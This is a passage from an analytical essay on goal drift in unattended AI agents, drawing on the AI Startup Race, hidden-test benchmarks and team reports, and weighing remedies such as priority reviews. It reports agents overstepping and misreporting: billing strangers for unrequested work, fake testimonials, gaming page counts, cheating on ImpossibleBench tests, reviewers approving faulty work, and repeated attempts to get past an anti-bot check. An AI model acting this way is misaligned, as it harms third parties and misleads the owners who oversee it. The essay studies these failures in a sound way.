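The evidence that the prompt mattered most is no stronger. All seven agents got the new prompt on the same day, so there was no group without it, and their notes shrank at about the same time. Three of the seven continued much as before, and a prompt that all seven received does not by itself explain why those three differed from the other four.

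In the first week, GLM made the fewest commits and pages but was the only agent with a reported number of users, which was 12. Vermeulen describes this as the least code and the best outcome. The 12 were visitors counted by Google Analytics, which GLM had requested on the first day and no other agent had installed. Codex had turned on a different counter, but the report doesn't give its figures, so it's unclear whether the other products had more visitors than GLM or fewer. Some of GLM's visitors may also have been readers of the race's public posts who were curious about the experiment and didn't need a calculator. By the second week, GLM was in sixth place.

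The claim that volume does not predict progress depends heavily on Gemini. The rank correlation between the number of pages after one week and the standings after two is 0.11, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Without Gemini it is 0.77, so among the other six, agents with more pages generally ranked higher. Six agents are too few to rule out chance, and whoever compiled the standings may have been impressed by a large site. Still, the race shows that an agent can raise its page count so far that the count stops working as a measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, but it doesn't show that page count is useless as a measure.

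All these comparisons rest on one run per agent. Gemini had eight sessions a day and GLM had two, and GLM lost three days when its allowance ran out. The agents also ran in different tools. Three of the seven used Claude Code, as Vermeulen notes in *I Gave 7 AI Agents $100 Each to Build Startups*.

The session counts conflict. The first week's table lists 11 sessions for Claude, but the same report quotes Claude's status in session 81. The table lists five for Kimi, but Vermeulen had already counted 14 by the fourth day. Kimi's reputation as the most efficient agent is based on 30.4 commits per session, which would drop below 11 if it had 14 sessions.

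The agents were also more supervised than the rules suggest. *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results* and the earlier posts record two fresh starts with better models, several changes to every agent's prompt and a hint to Gemini that it should ask for a domain, all within two weeks. The new prompt on the ninth day was close to a priority review, because it responded to agents that were building when they needed to sell. The race is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in the first few days, but weaker evidence of what they would do alone for weeks.

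The same difficulty affects AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work side by side. The agents once had a week to choose their own goals, and some of their later goals involved building products. But people made suggestions along the way, so a change in the agents' work could have come from the agents themselves or from one of those suggestions.

### What no revenue says about the products

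An agent can make a good product and still sell nothing in two weeks. The race's agents had no reputation and few ways to reach people. Reddit removed posts from new accounts, and social media posts reached nobody because the accounts had no followers. *AI Startup race* concludes that search engines were the only free channel that worked, and they can take weeks to list a new site. That makes Gemini's decision to write blog posts somewhat easier to justify, although hundreds of near-identical articles are a poor way to win readers.

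GLM had only 12 visitors, so its lack of sales is weak evidence about whether its product was useful. If 2% of visitors to a good product buy something, the chance that none of 12 visitors buys is 0.98^12, or about 78%. The product would need about 150 visitors for a 95% chance of at least one sale. Until an agent can attract that many, it can't use revenue to tell whether its product is useful.

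The race had no human competitor, and a person with $100 and two weeks might have earned nothing either. But after the first week, the agents had spent only $70 of their combined $700, on model costs, domains and hosting. None of it went to advertising, although all the products needed visitors.

An agent may do no better when its goal is simply to earn money. Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026) describes a 72-hour test by Bottleneck Labs. Each of the seven agents got a computer, an email address, a payment account and $300 in a real bank account, and was told to make as much money as it could. They made none, but together they sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work that nobody had requested.

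Lack of reach is a less likely explanation for this result. If every email had been a sales offer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of making no sales would have been about 6%. The invoices are also a more troubling proxy than blog posts, because an invoice normally follows a sale and its total can stand in for income. The agents produced invoices without making sales, so a dashboard that counted the amount billed would have made the business look successful.

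Three days is too short to tell whether the agents drifted. The instruction didn't limit how they could make money, so the invoices may have come from a poor goal. An agent with better judgement would have known not to send them, even without being told.

### What simulated businesses add

A simulation avoids the problem of finding customers. In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. YC-Bench and MerchantBench also score the profit of a simulated business. Because a simulation produces sales in every run, an evaluator can compare an agent's activity with its results.

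Suppose an agent sells 100 drinks a week at a profit of $1 each. It doubles its range from 20 products to 40, but customers still buy only 100 drinks a week, and $30 worth of the slower-selling products now expires each week. The weekly profit falls from $100 to $70. In the startup race, both versions of this business would have had no revenue, and the one with 40 products would have looked more complete.

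Profit alone doesn't reveal why an agent failed. An agent might lose money because it has stopped running the business, because it has forgotten something, or because it makes bad decisions with all the facts in front of it. An evaluator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Cause of the loss | What the agent does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost purpose | Argues with a supplier for weeks and stops refilling the machine | Repeating the goal |
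| Poor memory | Orders the same drinks twice because it has no note of the first order | An accurate list of stock and orders every morning |
| Poor judgement | Knows the usual price and still pays twice as much | A more capable model |

Only the first would be goal drift, and only if the agent had run the business properly before. In comparable cases from the race, Kimi's forgotten product was a failure of memory and Gemini's requests showed poor judgement. Claude's checks come closest to a loss of purpose.

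Breakdowns in the earlier vending simulation weren't clearly linked to a full context window. Poor memory could still have caused them, because an agent can overlook a fact in its window or never write it down.

Simulated businesses leave out much of the work of running a software company. An agent that stocks a vending machine has no code to maintain, so it can't lose money because an old booking function has become too hard to change. The simulation's designer also decides how customers respond. If an agent sells more after cutting its prices, this shows it understands those rules, but real customers might have wanted a different product.

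### More code without more users

Software can have the same gap between output and use when people decide what to build, as they did in a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. In that study, AI had raised coding activity much more than the number of software releases, and downloads hadn't risen to match.

The extra code may have gone into maintenance that doesn't show up in download counts, products that weren't ready, or work that nobody wanted. The gap could arise even if the agent hadn't lost track of its goal. Writing code now takes much less time, but finding people who need the result does not, and a person could use the time saved to add features as easily as Gemini used it to write blog posts.

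## What keeps an unreviewed agent on course, and at what cost

Most remedies for goal drift check or tidy an agent's work after it has chosen a task. Only a few affect which task it chooses, and nobody has tested these as thoroughly as the checks.

### A specification that lists what not to build

A specification can guide an agent's choice of task because the agent reads it before choosing. For the salon's app, it could describe the booking rules and add: "Do not build a blog, a gallery or a loyalty scheme. Repair any booking fault before adding a page." These instructions give the agent a reason to reject an idea, which a list of wanted features doesn't.

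The agents that Bai and colleagues tested rarely left their task. All of them had a full specification, so the result doesn't show how much the specification helped.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared four agents with and without instruction files such as AGENTS.md. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the files raised costs and had no significant effect on how many tasks the agents completed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, though it couldn't rule out a difference of up to 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. Neither study tested a list of exclusions, since the researchers had already chosen every task. Such a list might still work if agents mostly obey these files.

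Long instructions can defeat their purpose. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built entirely with Codex. The team began with one large AGENTS.md file, which crowded the task out of the agent's context and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and an agent runs regularly to find outdated ones.

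In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) describes using Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to build KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many computers). His first instruction file listed things the agents should stop doing, such as changing parts of the dashboard that belonged to someone else. A later guide covered about 90% of his reasons for rejecting the agents' changes, and he reports that the same mistakes stopped recurring.

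A list of exclusions covers only what its author foresaw, and a specification may describe features without ranking them. Schillace's word processor had a 947-line architecture specification, but the agent never built the ruler. A specification written by a model can also cause bloat. In an experiment at Anthropic, a planning agent with instructions to be ambitious turned a one-sentence request for a game maker into a specification with 16 features. An owner who wants a small app should therefore read a model's plan before the building starts.

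### Fresh sessions that reread the original goal

A harness can protect the goal between sessions by giving the agent the owner's original words each time, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Chen's experiment is good evidence for this. One model broke a rule that had been lost from its summary, and stopped once the rule was put back.

An agent may also stop following a rule that is still in its context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to finish every task but declares success with half the list undone. To counter this, the team inserted a short reminder when the rule became relevant. In early experiments, agents obeyed reminders that looked like user messages more often than reminders sent as system messages.

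If the owner changes the requirements, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing all the settled decisions into one new specification and restarting from it. Otherwise, the agent may keep patching work based on an earlier misunderstanding. The guide warns that the experiment behind this advice didn't involve coding agents working with tools and files.

Corrections also need to survive a restart. In *Notes from an autonomous build*, the software company mika describes having Claude build a system for scheduling background jobs. Each time a person corrected the main agent, the correction became a rule in a file that the agent reread whenever it resumed. There were about a dozen such rules, and no mistake recurs in the agent's log after the rule against it was added.

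Some models need fresh sessions more than others. The engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so he had to restart it with a clean context window. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and he dropped the restarts.

Restarting an agent doesn't clarify a vague goal or fix faults in the code. Schillace's agent began every session with a clean context and instructions from files, yet it kept passing over the ruler.

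### Tests that the builder cannot see or change

Hidden tests strengthen the gate. Someone other than the builder writes them, and the harness runs them where the agent can't read or edit them. For the salon, a hidden test could have two clients request the same slot at the same moment and check that exactly one succeeds.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for any of these remedies. It uses 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, working from the code it had left after the previous one, and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every test. Ten models completed an average of 51% of the chains, although they got about 95% of requests right when given them one at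 a time.

Much of that gap arises because small chances of failure compound across requests. If each request has an independent 95% chance of success, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the 39% of runs in which the agents missed no request and broke no earlier test.

In a separate comparison, agents failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when building on code with an unnoticed fault than when building on the human developers' code. When the agents' own code had passed the hidden tests, they did almost as well building on it as on the human code.

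Cuadron and Gupta then had the harness send the agent a message when verification failed and allow it one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained 1 to 22 points. Restarting an agent on the same code without the message didn't help. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on verified code.

The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain. They also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test, perhaps because it had to guess what was wrong. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as rejecting its work three times without explanation.

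An imperfect check can still work. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points. Anderson had more trouble with unreliable tests. One of his passed only about 85% of the time, so it randomly blocked good changes from merging, and he spent three days fixing it. The difference may be that Cuadron and Gupta's agents could look at the work again after a false alarm, and nearly always left it in a passing state.

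*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests from agents cut successful cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but some agents still found ways to cheat.

Someone also has to write the hidden tests for a new product, whereas Cuadron and Gupta could take theirs from existing projects. A gallery can pass all of these tests even if nobody wants it.

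### Reviewing agents that use the product

A second agent can review each change before the harness accepts it. In a controlled test by Cuadron and Gupta, ten models reviewed correct and faulty versions of the same work and judged 53% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Claude models were among the lenient reviewers, which accepted 77% to 95% of faulty versions. OpenAI's models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of correct versions.

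The engineer at Anthropic got better results from a reviewer that used the running product. He asked both a single agent and a team with a planner, a builder and an evaluator to build a game maker. The evaluator clicked through the app in a browser and sent work back if it fell below a set standard. The single agent's app looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The team's games worked, but its run cost more than 20 times as much. He compared only one run of each, and the planner may account for part of the improvement.

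The evaluator also needed several rounds of tuning. At first it found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway. In a later run with Claude Opus 4.6, the team built a music program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't move sound clips and that the record button didn't work.

mika used between four and seven reviewing agents for each pull request. They raised about 200 findings, of which about 45 proved correct, so most of the findings were false alarms that other agents had to investigate. Some reviewers looked for timing faults, while others used mutation testing to check the tests. After four rounds had found nothing more in the central part of the system, a reviewer with instructions to examine the whole system discovered that one customer could run another customer's task. The fault lay between two files that were each correct on their own.

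Eight more defects appeared only when mika deployed the system to a realistic environment, where at first it couldn't run a single task. This, like the example of Anthropic's evaluator, suggests that a reviewer should run the product as well as read its code.

These reviewers checked whether the work was correct but not whether it was worth doing. Anthropic's evaluator approved each stage's plan in advance, but it judged the plan against the planner's own specification. If that specification had included a gallery for the salon, the evaluator would have made sure the gallery worked without checking whether the salon needed one.

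### Design limits and scheduled clean-up

An automatic design limit blocks code that breaks a set structure. Lopopolo's team divided each area of its product into fixed layers, and an automatic check rejects code that depends on a layer it isn't allowed to use. Other checks limit file size and enforce consistent names. Their error messages include repair instructions, so Codex gets them when its code fails a check.

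The product still accumulated poor code because Codex copied patterns from existing code, including bad ones. For a time, the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up. It then wrote down principles, such as using shared helper code instead of writing new versions, and scheduled Codex tasks to find violations and propose small repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and they then merge automatically.

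Lopopolo gives no measurements of the code before and after these changes, so the evidence that they helped is one team's judgement. Orlanski and colleagues' prompt experiment showed that cleaner code doesn't necessarily work better.

The schedule may matter as much as the task. Schillace also put maintenance on his agent's list, but the agent could keep choosing other tasks, whereas OpenAI's clean-up tasks run at regular intervals. An owner could set the harness to reserve every fifth session for maintenance, so the agent can't postpone it.

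Tidying code doesn't shrink a product that has too many features. The salon's owner could schedule a monthly session in which the agent may only propose features to delete, with evidence that clients don't use them. A person should probably approve the list, since clients may still need a feature they rarely use, such as an annual receipt for taxes. None of these teams reports trying this.

### Measures of use in place of output

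Measuring how people use the product changes how the agent ranks its tasks. The salon's harness could record how many clients start a booking, how many complete it and how many appointments clash, instead of counting finished pages. If completed bookings fell, a repair would move up the agent's list. Another gallery page would raise the score only if it led to more bookings.

Anderson's system checks data from the live dashboard every hour and opens a task when errors increase. It also surveys users after their fifth session. These signals can reveal faults that the tests miss, but he doesn't compare his system with one that lacks them.

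He also guided the system less directly, by having it record how often he accepted each type of change and give more weight to the types he usually accepted. He accepted 62% of accessibility changes, so they got a high weight. The category he calls "operator" had 11 accepted changes and 129 rejected ones, so the system stopped working on it.

That saved effort, but acceptance reflects what the agents do well as much as what users need. An important type of work may have a low rate because it is hard. Once its weight is zero, the agents stop attempting it, so its rate can't rise even if a better model arrives. The same rule might have made Schillace's agent drop the ruler permanently after a few failed attempts.

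Anderson warns that an automated system can pursue a proxy and drift away from what users value, yet much of his evidence of success measures output. For example, the number of issues closed per day rose from 4 in January to 150 in April 2026, but automatic checks also opened issues, so this count doesn't show how much users benefited.

Measures of use also need enough users, which a new product like those in the startup race may not have.

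### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule specifies when the agent or harness should abandon a task, wait or end the run. On its first night, Schillace's word processor made 514 attempts to get past an anti-bot system that had begun to challenge its connection to the model. Anderson's system gives up on an issue after three failed attempts, records it as skipped and notifies him.

In the salon's app, that rule could do harm if nobody read the notice, because the agent would skip the double-booking fault after three attempts and return to building pages. A better rule would also stop the agent from building any new features until a person answered, though it might then be idle for days.

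Agents also need permission to change nothing, although in Gloaguen and colleagues' controlled test that permission made an agent more likely to ignore real faults. Anderson describes one case where leaving the program alone was right. A user reported that the dashboard showed a group of servers as healthy when an application on them wasn't running. Within ten minutes, the system explained that the label referred to the servers, not the applications.

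A rule can also end the whole run when the agent has finished an agreed list. In a Microsoft project to build a text-based interface, Schillace instead told the agent to keep adding sensible features if it ran out of work, then left for the weekend. The agent ran for 38 hours, started 440 sub-agents and made 167 commits.

Schillace attributes the length of the weekend run to careful planning, good tests and a main agent that only assigned work. He used all three again for the later word processor and added maintenance tasks. Both projects averaged about four commits an hour, but the word processor project ran for 39 days. The weekend run lasted only about 4% as long, so it may have ended before poor priorities became obvious. He doesn't report how useful its features were.

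### Teams that kept control of direction

OpenAI's product is the best example of people directing the work without having to read the code. Three engineers began the project in August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. After five months, the repository had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

The engineers set priorities, turned users' comments into conditions the work had to meet, and checked the results. They could review a pull request but didn't have to. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have, though the team didn't build a second version for comparison, and OpenAI sells Codex. He says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

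mika kept even more control over direction. People had settled the design in nine planning documents before Claude started, including about 20 weaknesses that the tests had to cover. During the two and a half days of work, the operator stepped in about 55 times, or roughly once an hour, excluding a final 12-hour test that nobody touched. He granted permissions, unblocked equipment, corrected the main agent and made decisions that the plan had reserved for a person, but he wrote none of the platform's code.

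The agents added about 14,000 lines, of which 54% were tests. The model use would have cost about $2,000 at list prices. The resulting code handled only two of mika's roughly 38 types of task, and no person had reviewed it when the company published its account. The project shows that agents can follow a settled design for days with frequent help, but not that they can choose what to build.

At KubeStellar, users influence the project's direction by opening issues, and agents often have a fix ready within half an hour. This keeps the work close to what users ask for, but a project that accepts every request will keep growing. Anderson, writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, says it is still his job to decide what is worth building and what to refuse.

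For most of the project, the maintainer also approved each change before it merged. In April 2026 he let agents merge verified changes themselves. They merged more than 20 pull requests in the first week, and he reports no production incidents during that time, but a week is too short to tell how the product will develop. He acknowledges that his account covers only one maintainer and one successful project.

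Alien Brain Trust's *Why We Killed Paperclip* describes a small business's system of agents acting as chief executive, technology chief and finance chief. For a few months, the agents chose tasks, wrote code and drafted articles. Each morning the owner found a long list of notifications about work that made sense piece by piece but wasn't what the business needed that week. Once, the business had to undo a week of work. It shut the system down because reviewing the output took longer than doing the work would have, and partly because of the running costs.

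The problem the owner calls drift may have been an outdated goal. If the business's needs changed each week and nobody told the agents, they could have gone wrong by following the old priorities. The owner also seems to have spent much of the time reviewing finished work. A short look at the agents' plans might have prevented some of that reviewing, but nobody can check this because the account doesn't include the hours spent.

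The business now gives each agent one narrow job. One tests the business's courses every day and reports the results. Another drafts articles on request, and a person approves them.

### What a priority review costs

The agents in the startup race made 1,027 commits in the first week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 86 hours. Reviewing each of the seven agents' to-do lists for 30 minutes would take 3.5 hours.

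Five minutes may be too short to review large changes. OpenAI's repository contains about 670 lines for every pull request the team merged, so a person would have to read more than 130 lines a minute to finish in that time.

In half an hour, a reviewer could compare an agent's backlog with the original brief, see what the agent had finished since the last review, and delete or reorder the remaining tasks. Such a review would have shown that Gemini was neglecting its payment system, which someone reading its blog posts one commit at a time could easily miss.

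The shorter review would miss anything the agent's records left out or got wrong. That includes Kimi's forgotten first product and the salon's double-booking fault, which the list would show as fixed. It would also miss security faults and tangled code.

Using each product for ten minutes would bring the total to about 4 hours and 40 minutes. That would probably expose DeepSeek's broken site and the fake testimonials on Claude's site. It would rarely catch a fault that appears only when two clients book at once, so the salon would still need a hidden test.

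The best interval between reviews depends on how much wasted work the owner can tolerate. The race's agents averaged 147 commits each in the first week. If an agent starts choosing the wrong work at a random moment and a person notices at the next review, the agent will make an average of about 73 misdirected commits with weekly reviews, or about 10 with daily reviews. But daily reviews take 3.5 hours a week for a single product. It makes sense to review often at first, then less often if the agent's choices need few corrections.

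No study has compared otherwise identical unattended agents with and without such reviews. In the table, "controlled" means researchers compared agents with and without the remedy, or compared reviewers' judgements with known answers.

| Remedy | Fault addressed | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification with exclusions | Unwanted features | Controlled for instruction files, with no clear gain in correctness; exclusions untested | Planning time and more text for the agent to read |
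| Fresh sessions with the original goal | Lost or distorted instructions | Controlled, good for restoring lost rules; mixed for restarts | Repeated reading |
| Hidden tests with feedback | Faults that later work builds on | Controlled, strong | Writing the tests; 47–294 extra model calls per 20 requests |
| Reviewing agents | Faults that the builder overlooks | Controlled, poor for judging finished code; single-team reports for using the running product | From extra model calls to over 20 times the cost of one agent |
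| Automatic design limits | Tangled or inconsistent code | One team's report | Early design work and upkeep of the rules |
| Scheduled clean-up and deletion | Accumulating code and features | One team's report for clean-up; deletion of unused features untested | Regular sessions and short reviews |
| Measures of use | Work that benefits nobody | Single-team reports | Data collection and enough users |
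| Stopping rules | Endless retries and needless changes | Controlled for permission to change nothing; one team's report for a retry limit | Idle time and some neglected faults |
| Priority review by a person | Wrong choice of work | Several single-team reports, no control | About 30 minutes per product per review |
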